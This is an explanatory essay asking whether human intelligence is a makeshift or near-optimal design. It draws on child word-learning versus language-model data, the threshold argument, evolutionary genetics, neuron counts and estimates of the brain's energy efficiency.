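# Is human intelligence a makeshift or an optimum, and can its abilities be built into machines?

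## The question, its terms and the positions people hold

Human intelligence is the set of abilities that let people perceive, remember, learn, reason, use language and plan. Researchers disagree about how good a design it is. Some regard the human mind as a makeshift that natural selection assembled from older parts, barely good enough to start a technological civilisation. Others think it comes close to the best that a brain of its size and energy supply could do, or that people learn by a method machines still lack. Each view has implications for artificial intelligence (AI), both for how hard it is to build human abilities into machines and for how far machines could then surpass people. The usual reference point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks.

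### Brains and language models in outline

A brain computes with neurons, cells that send electrical pulses to one another across small junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and much of what a person knows is stored in the pattern of strengths.

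An artificial neural network loosely copies this arrangement in software. It has numbers called weights in place of synapses, and a model's size is the number of weights it has. To train the network, a program gives it an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next example. In a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

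Engineers measure this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb estimates a training run's total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

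The substrate is the physical material that does the computing, which is neurons in a brain and silicon chips in a computer. The base learning algorithm is the general procedure that turns experience into ability, as distinct from what the learner has learned by using it. In a language model, this procedure is the loop of predicting and adjusting. Nobody has established what the brain's procedure is, or whether it has only one.

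### A missing ability and two explanations of it

Language models write fluently, but they need far more words than a child does to become fluent. Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, while even openly published models train on trillions. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ words for early childhood and 10¹² to 10¹³ for many current models, a difference of four to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The comparison is crude because, as *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) cautions, web text is not speech to a child, and children also see, touch and get answers. Still, no plausible correction closes a gap of that size. Models have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of experience to reach a given level of ability.

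Children's ability to learn from little data could be a simple trick that engineers will reproduce or a sign of something special. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, leans towards the second view. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he allowed that evolution might explain how quickly people learn to see and move, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But he argued that people also learn programming and modern mathematics quickly and reliably, and evolution cannot have prepared them for those. He inferred that people simply have a better way of learning than current machines do, and that it depends on some undiscovered principle.

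Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes the other side. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, he accepted that the gap is real and called it a puzzle, but guessed that it probably does not matter. He argued that a brain begins life with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model begins with random weights, so its training has to do some of what evolution and childhood learning do for a person. He added that a trained model adapts quickly to whatever material a user gives it.

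His account is weakest where Sutskever challenges it, on skills too recent for evolution to have shaped. But these skills may still depend partly on inheritance. Programming, for example, might draw on much older capacities for language, space and sequence.

Frank's own study gives an idea of what the missing ingredient might look like. He used parents' checklists of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, and modelled a child's word-learning ability θ at age t as

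θ(t) = ξ + κ · log(t/a₀) + log H

Here ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, a₀ is a reference age and H is a constant for waking hours. If the exponent κ is 1, an hour of speech adds the same amount to learning at every age. If κ is above 1, it adds more as the child gets older. Frank's estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. He then trained small GPT-2 models, an early type of language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their values clustered around 1. He suggests that children's values may be higher because their memory and processing speed mature and because they use the words they know to work out the ones they don't. He also warns that the evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment that changed one of these factors.

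Tests of grammar show a similar pattern. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports tests of binding, the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. Models trained on 10 million words did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. Their scores levelled off at about 75 per cent even with 100 million words, while children reach 90 per cent by the age of six. These results could mean that the input holds structure current models fail to use, or that children bring something beyond this kind of statistical learning.

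Sutskever takes the existence of people as proof that the ability can be built, though he adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), holds a similar view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he counts language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence. Yet he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, "totally curable". So "special" can refer to a principle that machines lack now but could gain later.

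### Four claims that people run together

Talk of the human mind as special usually mixes up four claims:

- The brain is well designed for its constraints.
- Human performance is near the ceiling of the tasks people do.
- Human intelligence rests on one general learning algorithm and not on many special parts.
- Something in human intelligence resists engineering.

A design is optimal under constraints if no other design does better within the same fixed limits, such as energy, materials, skull size and evolutionary history. If a limit is relaxed, a different design may be better. The performance ceiling is the best result that any system could achieve on a task with the information available, regardless of those limits. A kludge is a working solution assembled from whatever parts were available, which a designer starting from scratch would do differently. The standard example is the human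 retina, whose nerve fibres lie in front of the cells that detect light.

The brain could be the best possible organ for its energy budget without reaching the highest possible performance at every task. A pocket calculator is better at multiplying ten-digit numbers because it does not also have to recognise faces and keep a body upright.

Noughts and crosses shows that whether human performance has reached the ceiling is separate from the other questions. A careful child never loses at the game, and no machine can improve on that against a perfect opponent. Human play is therefore at the ceiling, and a beginner can program a perfect player in an afternoon. The child's success doesn't show whether the brain is well designed or how many parts it has.

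A single general algorithm may work poorly, and it need not be mysterious. Engineers built every part of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model. It learned by one general procedure from about a billion words of fiction, as Amodei recalls, and it generalised poorly to other kinds of text.

Someone could also think the mind is a badly built jumble, mediocre at most tasks, and still believe that only living tissue can run it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, comes close to this view in his Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He accepts that any computer could imitate any other given unlimited time and memory. But he argues that real machines have neither, so very human-like thought at a useful speed needs very human-like tissue. His argument would hold whether the mind is well or badly designed, because it concerns the material and resources needed to run it.

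### What the claims predict about AI

Of these questions, the two that matter most for forecasting are whether the design of human intelligence is simple or complicated, and how far human performance is below the maximum possible.

| | Human performance near the ceiling | Human performance far below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple design** | Building AI is quick once someone finds the method. Machines match people and then gain mainly in speed, price and number. | Building AI is quick once someone finds the method. Machines go far past people, since more computation improves the same method. |
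| **Complicated design** | Building AI is slow and goes ability by ability. Machines end up about level with people in quality. | Copying people is slow and the results are uneven. Each finished part can go far past people. |

The prediction "quick once someone finds the method" is weaker than it may sound, because even a short algorithm can take decades to discover. We can infer a good deal from a simple design about how fast progress would be after the discovery, but little about when the discovery will happen.

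The table also shows why calling the mind a kludge settles little about AI, because it can support both a long wait for human-level AI and machines that far surpass people once it comes. If the mind is a kludge, a better design exists by definition, which favours the view that machines could surpass people. But a kludge tends to have many parts that depend on one another in ways nobody planned, which makes it hard to copy. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, describes this difficulty in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He saw the mind as a bundle of specialised programs, each with its own way of storing information. Anyone who rebuilds it also has to build the common formats that let the programs exchange results, and the rules for which program overrides which.

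Engineers can get round this by not copying at all. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, observed that translation programs could not answer basic questions about what they had just translated, and argued that big data was bringing researchers no closer to the innate assumptions that let people make sense of the world. Language models now routinely answer such questions. Nobody had to identify the innate assumptions first, although the models need the enormous amounts of text described above.

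People can also easily see kludges where there are none. A 2026 review, *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, lists four possible explanations for an apparent flaw in the mind. It could be a true kludge, left over from the path evolution took. It could be an adaptation, as when people startle at harmless noises because missing a predator would be worse. It could be a trade-off, in which improving one feature would worsen another. Or it could be a mismatch, like an appetite that suited scarcity but leads people to overeat when food is plentiful.

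It is hard to tell whether limited memory is a flaw or an advantage. Marcus compares human memory unfavourably with a computer's, which gives each item an address and retrieves it directly. In response, the review cites a 1993 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on grammatical relationships. With its full memory, the network failed to learn the core concepts. It learned them when Elman made it forget everything after a few words and then lengthened its memory in stages. The experiment shows that a limit can help a learner, but one small network cannot show that human forgetfulness serves the same purpose.

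### Who holds which position

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, describes the mind in his 2008 book *Kluge* as a clumsy but effective patchwork, with newer deliberate reasoning on top of older reflexes. Tooby agrees about the "tricks, hacks, and heuristics" and denies that any master algorithm exists. But he thinks evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of possible programs, so he belongs in the table's cell for people who think intelligence is complicated and far from its ceiling. The economist Robin Hanson also expects intelligence to consist of many accumulated parts, with no single decisive insight behind it.

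Cannell holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he argues that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that the genome supplies only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He also thinks the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. He therefore sees the brain as well designed and as relying on one learning algorithm, and he still expects engineers to build its abilities into machines. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks most of the brain learns from scratch, while a smaller set of inborn circuits supplies its drives.

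Other writers care mainly about how far human intelligence falls short of the maximum possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". His reason, the threshold argument, is that humans started one because they were the first species able to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Neither remark depends on whether the mind is simple or complicated.

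The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines can surpass people by so much. They argue that in some important tasks, such as forecasting elections, performance is limited mostly by chance, and skilled humans are already near that limit. They also expect AI to be a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a technology with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij makes the strongest claim about the difficulty of engineering human abilities. She argues that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable.

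### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kelly, who writes The Technium, objects to the terms of the whole discussion. He denies that intelligence is a ladder with mice below people and machines above. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He thinks that minds are different mixtures of many abilities and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

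One reply is to define a single scale anyway. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, take theirs from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who score an agent π by its performance across all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ. V is the agent's expected reward on the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler tasks count for more. This answers the objection that a general scale is meaningless. It helps much less in ranking actual minds, because nobody can compute the score and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide, and expect real systems to be strong on some tasks and weak on others.

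A more practical reply is to drop the single scale and consider the limit of performance on each task separately. Kelly's position allows this, since he grants that every dimension of thought has a limit. Machines could still overtake people even if, as he also argues, no design can be best at everything. Trade-offs apply when resources are fixed, and a machine with far more memory and energy than a brain could fall short of the best possible performance on every task and still beat people at all of them.

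He also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. His own examples provide some. Squirrels remember locations better than people do, and calculators are better at arithmetic, so people are plainly below the maximum at both. People have reached the maximum at noughts and crosses. Nobody has worked out what the best possible performance would be at running a company or judging a novel.

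## What evolution and genetics show

Bostrom's remark that humans are the stupidest species able to start a technological civilisation also appears in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). There he adds that humans are not "in any sense optimally adapted" to the niche they filled (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). The remark depends on the fact that natural selection is slower than technological change. A species that gradually becomes more intelligent should therefore start a civilisation soon after it first can, and its members will still be near the minimum level needed when they begin to ask how intelligent they are.

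### The threshold argument step by step

A blog post, Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, sets out the reasoning in more detail. It needs four premises:

- Natural selection raises intelligence slowly. The change from rat-like brains to chimp-like brains took about 50 million years, and the change from there to human brains took about 5 million more.
- Civilisation develops quickly. Only about 12,000 years separate the first farms from computers.
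- People began to build a civilisation as soon as they were intelligent enough.
- Evolution has had too little time since then to make people much more intelligent.

If all four are true, people today have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, because their less intelligent ancestors could not start one and more intelligent descendants have not had time to evolve.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the standard arithmetic for how slow selection is. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a fitness of 1 + s, where the population average is 1. The mutation has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 people, the probability is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations. At 25 years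 per generation, that is about 22,000 years, nearly twice as long as people have farmed.

This arithmetic describes one new mutation, though. A population already contains many genetic variants that affect intelligence, and selection can make all the helpful ones slightly more common at once. Breeders predict the change with the equation R = h²S, where R is the rise in the next generation's average, h² is the share of the variation that comes from the added effects of genes, and S is how far the parents' average lies above the average of their whole generation. A standard deviation measures the typical spread of a trait, and is 15 points on an IQ test. If h² is 0.5 and parents are just 0.02 standard deviations above average, the population rises by 0.01 standard deviations per generation. Over the 480 generations since farming began, the total would be 4.8 standard deviations, or 72 IQ points.

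The example is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that selection for intelligence was nearly that steady. But it means that 12,000 years is not too short in principle. The threshold argument is stronger for the last 500 years. In those 20 generations, the same selection would add 0.2 standard deviations, while people went from early printing presses to spacecraft.

### The long wait before farming

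The weakest premise is that people began farming as soon as they were able to. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old (Klotz, 2026, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*), and clear signs of symbolic thought date from about 77,000 years ago. People lived without farms for about 96 per cent of the species' existence.

Farming began independently in ten or more places within a few thousand years. People in the Fertile Crescent were growing wheat, barley and lentils by about 10,000 BCE. People in central Mexico were growing maize, beans and squash a few thousand years later, after the sea had covered the land bridge between Asia and America. The same improvement in the brain is unlikely to have appeared in all these separate populations at about the same time. But they all experienced a change of climate when the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago and growing seasons became more reliable.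 If this explains the timing, people may have been intelligent enough to farm for tens of thousands of years before the climate allowed it.

Defenders of the threshold argument can reasonably reply that people may not have been quite intelligent enough to farm before the last ice age, which began about 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed in the warm period before it, yet archaeologists have found no farms from that time. Even if people then were intelligent enough, a delay of 100,000 years is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 7 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. If the climate explanation is right, people were somewhat more intelligent than farming required, but they could still be close to the minimum on an evolutionary timescale.

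The reply assumes that people's brains held them back in the earlier warm period. They might instead have lacked knowledge, or a population large enough to preserve it.

Even if the threshold argument is entirely correct, it gives only the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, which doesn't tell us the maximum that physics permits. The first steam engines were barely good enough to pump water out of mines, but nobody could have worked out the maximum efficiency of heat engines from that fact. Sadi Carnot derived it from the theory of heat. Technically Exists considers it unlikely that this minimum and maximum for intelligence are the same. That is sensible, since there is no known reason for them to coincide, but the evidence for a much higher maximum has to come from elsewhere.

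### Culture as an explanation of human success

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to know-how that builds up over generations, more than any one person could invent. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on nardoo, a fern that is toxic unless prepared properly. The explorers had human intelligence and strong motivation, but they didn't know the full preparation. They ate nardoo without it and grew weaker, and all but one of the stranded men died.

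If Henrich is right, we should expect a long gap between modern brains and farming, because techniques take time to accumulate. The critical threshold would also be a different one, the ability to copy other people accurately enough that a group gains knowledge faster than it loses it.

An experiment published by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in 2007 supports this view. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that humans first pull ahead in social learning. It does not show that adults reason about the physical world like chimpanzees, because children go on developing long after that age.

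The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* takes this idea further, in what it labels speculation. Perhaps humans have an inborn capacity for complex language that other species lack, and are otherwise only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. Our technology would then make the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee brain look much larger than it is. A species can acquire language only once, so a machine that surpassed us would not make a second jump of the same kind, and AI might produce geniuses but nothing incomprehensibly beyond them.

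This is hard to test by separating language from the rest of intelligence, because few children have grown up without language, and those who did usually suffered severe neglect as well. Genie, an American girl whose family kept her isolated until she was 13, had an estimated mental age of five to eight when she was 14. Abuse and lack of stimulation could explain that delay even if her lack of language did not contribute to it.

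Yudkowsky considers a similar objection, that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might multiply what a species can do, while going from a little to perfect sharing might add much less. He replies that the printing press also brought very large gains, long after speech and writing, which would be odd if one threshold accounted for nearly all the gains. He also finds it implausible that such a young species is already 99 per cent of the way past every important threshold, when it might be 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. The printing press is a good example, but the percentages are guesses, because humans are the only species known to have crossed the threshold.

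James Miles, a writer on evolutionary theory, draws the opposite conclusion from culture. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, he argues that once shared ideas hold large groups together, natural selection no longer acts on intelligence. Evolved minds anywhere in the universe would then stop at about our level. Miles accepts that civilisation starts near a threshold of intelligence, but he treats that threshold as an upper limit too. But his argument limits only what natural selection will produce and leaves open what other minds are possible. It also requires selection on intelligence to have stopped completely. Culture changes which traits help people have children, but it doesn't make everyone equally likely to have children.

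### Whether the gains were getting harder

If human intelligence were close to a limit, we might expect its evolution to have slowed. Yudkowsky finds no sign that it did. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million.

The names of fossils don't measure intelligence, so the second step may have been smaller. Yudkowsky therefore adds an argument from brain size. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20, and extra thinking brought no further benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the spare energy elsewhere. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew until they were about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. The benefit of more thinking must therefore have continued to outweigh the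 energy it used as brains improved.

He also argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the one before, other species would have been catching up. Chimpanzees, for example, might have acquired a simple language while humans were still developing complex grammar. This argument is less convincing, because humans did have close competitors. Neanderthals lived until about 40,000 years ago and may have had larger brains than ours.

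Selection on the brain probably also became stronger over time, as Yudkowsky accepts, because competition between early humans depended more and more on thinking. Stronger selection could hide some increase in the difficulty of improving the brain, but he argues that it could not hide a very steep one, since mutations with tiny benefits usually disappear before they spread. The fossil record is therefore good evidence against such a steep increase below the human level, but it is no evidence either way about one just above it.

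### What is inside the brains of other species

For many years, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, though no one had properly counted them. The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, then counting the neurons' nuclei in small samples. In 2009, she, Frederico Azevedo and other colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, which is about what an ordinary primate would have if its brain were as large as ours.

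Humans benefit greatly from having a primate brain, because the number of neurons in primate brains increases roughly in proportion to brain mass. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, so the number rises more slowly. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

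These counts suggest that evolution made the human brain mostly by enlarging an existing plan. Yudkowsky explains why we should expect this. If mutation B is useful only to animals that already have mutation A, B cannot spread until A is common. A mutation that depends on both cannot spread until B is common too. Complicated new machinery needs many such steps in sequence, but only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Still, neuron counts don't measure how the cells connect or how long they remain able to learn, and small genetic changes could have large effects on both.

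Some birds have more compact brains than primates do. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and a macaque monkey's is about the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain. This may partly explain why crows and parrots can solve some problems as well as apes can.

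The human brain is not the best evolved design by every measure, since natural selection has packed neurons more tightly in some birds. We don't know whether the bird design would work in a brain of 1.3 kilograms, because no bird has ever had one. Evolution has left many such combinations untried. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, map natural and artificial minds by their features and find large empty regions. They attribute the gaps to a mixture of evolutionary accident, physical constraint and the limits of engineering. In their map of the simplest minds, which have no neurons, they regard the empty regions as possibilities that neither evolution nor engineers have yet realised. We cannot tell from an empty region alone which of these causes produced it.

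### Why evolution has not made people more intelligent

If the brain could be better in some respect, why have people not already evolved that way? Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. They proposed it in *The Wisdom of Nature* as a test for drugs and other interventions meant to enhance people, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updated it. Bostrom and Sandberg think the widespread feeling that nature knows best contains some truth, because people who tamper with complex systems they poorly understand often do harm. If no one can answer the question for a proposed intervention, there is a presumption against it, as the reference entry *evolution heuristic* explains. There are three kinds of good answer.

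The trade-offs that shaped human intelligence have changed, because most people no longer live in the environment they evolved for. A brain that needed more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, and a larger head makes birth riskier. Cheap food and surgery have relaxed both limits. A computer relaxes them much further, since birth doesn't limit its size and it can draw as much power as its owner will pay for.

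Another answer is that selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which are not always the traits people value. Yudkowsky mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many of his colleagues regarded as the most intelligent person they had met, had only one child. A gene that made people brilliant at mathematics but slightly less interested in having families would tend to disappear, although many people would count it as an improvement.

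Klotz goes further and questions whether general intelligence has much survival value at all. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The comparison is uneven because it sets a whole group of species against a single one, but he is right that a large brain wastes energy in a stable environment. Human-level intelligence may therefore be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh the energy it uses, so we should not take its rarity as a sign that minds can hardly get any better.

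The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change. Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, so natural selection cannot take a design apart and start again. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient and exists inside cells as part of the molecular machine that makes their fuel. No animal has wheels instead of legs, partly because a half-formed wheel would be useless. An engineer can design the finished wheel directly. The backwards retina probably results from the same kind of restriction.

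*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, makes the best case that improving mental abilities has two kinds of drawbacks. First, increasing an ability too far can worsen performance on the same task. The effects of drugs that improve concentration often follow an inverted U, so people who start with poor attention get better, while those who start with good attention gain nothing or get worse. Second, improving one ability can impair another. For example, someone who concentrates harder on a page may be slower to notice a fire.

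These findings are good evidence that people are near a local optimum, a design that small adjustments tend to make worse. But a drug acts on a finished brain and leaves the rest of its design unchanged, so we can't tell from these findings whether a better design exists. Hills and Hertwig's argument is therefore a strong reason to be sceptical about smart pills, but a weaker reason to be sceptical about machines, which need not begin from the human design.

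### Differences between people

People vary a great deal in intelligence, although their brains are very similar. This similarity is part of the appeal of Yudkowsky's suggestion that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is small. If tiny differences in the brain separate the two, a machine that reached the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's almost at once.

Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, thinks this inference is a mistake. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing a broken rocket car may take only an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Someone whose home-made car also barely crawls might be two centuries of engineering away from a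 rocket car.

People may differ for the same reason. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and selection gradually removes them. If this balance causes much of the variation in intelligence, the range of ability would always be wide, however hard it was to design a better brain. We could not then use the width of the range to predict how quickly AI will cross it. Grace's argument requires only a reasonable chance that harmful mutations cause much of the variation, and she does not claim to know how much they cause.

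Genetic studies fit her picture in one respect, since they find a great many variants with tiny effects and no single gene for high intelligence. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA of about 270,000 people and linked 205 regions of the genome to scores on cognitive tests. Together, all the variants they measured predicted only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Brain size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3 according to Yudkowsky, who warns that childhood nutrition or disease could affect both.

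The physicist Stephen Hsu has used the large number of variants to estimate how intelligent a person could be. A simplified version of his calculation goes as follows. Suppose that n places in the genome affect intelligence, and each person has two copies of each. Suppose also that half of all copies in the population are the favourable version, and that every favourable copy adds the same amount. An average person then has n favourable copies out of a possible 2n. By the ordinary statistics of coin tosses, the standard deviation of that number is √(n/2). Someone with every favourable copy would therefore be this many standard deviations above average:

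n / √(n/2) = √(2n)

With 10,000 places, the answer is about 141 standard deviations of genetic variation alone. If genes account for half of all the variation in test scores, that equals about 100 standard deviations of the scores. Hsu gives the same figure in his essay *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014) and translates it into more than 1,000 IQ points.

There are good reasons not to take this number literally. Adding up small effects works fairly well within about 5 or 6 standard deviations of the average, a range that includes almost everyone who has ever lived. At 100 standard deviations, the effects could interfere with one another. For example, two variants that each strengthen the same connection may help separately but cause seizures together. Hsu points out that breeders have pushed crops and livestock many standard deviations beyond their original range, which shows that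 gains can continue for a long time. But broiler chickens, bred for rapid growth, often have bad legs and weak hearts.

The studies also find correlations, and some of these have other causes. A variant may lie next to the one that matters. Parents who pass on certain genes may also provide a different home. Researchers can reduce the home's influence on the results by comparing brothers and sisters. In a 2022 study of schooling with about 3 million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found that the apparent effect of a genetic score shrank by nearly half when they looked within families.

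Another problem is the scale itself, because psychologists set IQ scores by ranking people against one another and fitting the ranks to a bell curve. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of people. A score of 1,000 matches no rank in any population, so it cannot describe how well someone would think.

Even so, if thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence even slightly, the chance that anyone has ever inherited all the favourable ones is practically zero. The most intelligent people so far are therefore very unlikely to be the most intelligent that human genes allow. The possible gain could be a few standard deviations or far more. If Grace is right about broken parts, much of it would come from the existing design working properly.

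### Selection since the first farms

Ancient DNA now lets researchers test directly whether people have changed since farming began. Yudkowsky was surprised by a 2007 claim from John Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change may have become a hundred times faster since then, although much of it may concern skin colour and the digestion of milk and wheat. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 people alive today. They identified 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. They also reported that selection had favoured combinations of variants that today go with higher intelligence test scores, higher household income and more years of schooling.

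The researchers caution that they know what these variants correlate with in modern industrial societies, but not what the variants did for a Bronze Age farmer. Selection could not have favored years of schooling before schools existed. The variants might have affected health, the timing of parenthood or something that no one has thought to measure. The difficulties with correlations in living people apply here too, and a score built from modern DNA may work poorly for people who lived thousands of years ago. The study therefore cannot show that early farmers were less intelligent than their descendants, and it provides no basis for ranking present-day populations.

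Evidence that humans have kept evolving since farming began counts against the simplest version of the threshold argument, which assumes that human biology has not changed since then. It counts even more against Miles's claim that culture ended selection. But it doesn't change the estimate of how far intelligence could go. Every brain that biologists can study grew from living cells, inside a body that had to eat and reproduce. Comparing these brains can show that a particular feature of ours could be better. A macaw's neurons, for example, are more tightly packed. Estimating how much better a mind could be without those biological limits requires evidence from physics and from the tasks that minds perform.

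## How close the brain is to physical limits

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. Physicists can calculate the least energy that certain steps of a computation need, so they can try to work out how much of that power a brain wastes. The more it wastes, the more computation evolution or engineers could still get from the same energy.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

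A bit is a single yes-or-no piece of information. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one must release a minimum amount of heat, which Physics World gives as

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Under the laws of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the surroundings must take in heat to compensate. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is so little that nobody managed to measure it for 50 years. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first successful measurement, in which physicists used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead and tracked the bead as it flipped between them.

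For comparison, suppose the brain shares its 20 watts among 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second. The energy for each event is

20 / 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules

That is about 70 million times Landauer's minimum. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put a single neuron at 10⁷ times the minimum, and at more than 10⁹ times once they included inhibition, the signals that make a neuron less likely to fire. They found this disturbing because several other measurements suggest that evolution has optimised the brain's use of energy.

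The figure of 70 million assumes that a synapse only erases one bit each time it is active. If each activation is equivalent to 1,000 bit erasures, the gap falls to 70,000, and if it is equivalent to 100,000, the gap falls to about 700. Much of the disagreement about the brain's efficiency is therefore about how much computation a synapse does each time it is active.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the practical limit

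Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, is the wrong standard for a working computer. One reason is that heat makes particles move at random, which can flip a bit. If an energy barrier of height E protects the bit, the chance of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, this chance is one half, so the bit is useless. To reduce it to one in 10¹⁵, the barrier has to be about 50 times as high.

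Signals also have to travel. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile uses at least one unit of energy to pass on a bit. For a reliable signal, this comes to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. He estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, or a million kilometres, which carries about 10 bits per second. The minimum power for the wiring is then

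10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

Cannell thinks each synaptic event is equivalent to multiplying the incoming signal by the strength of the synapse. A synapse does this with a flow of charged particles, and the size of the flow varies at random. If N particles cross on average, the variation is about √N, so the synapse can distinguish about √N levels of signal. Eight bits of precision, or 256 levels, therefore requires about 256² particles, or 65,000. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and allows each particle about five times Landauer's minimum energy. His estimate for the whole brain is between 0.1 and 1 watt.

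Wiring and synapses together would therefore need at least about a watt. Cannell takes the brain's actual power use to be 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

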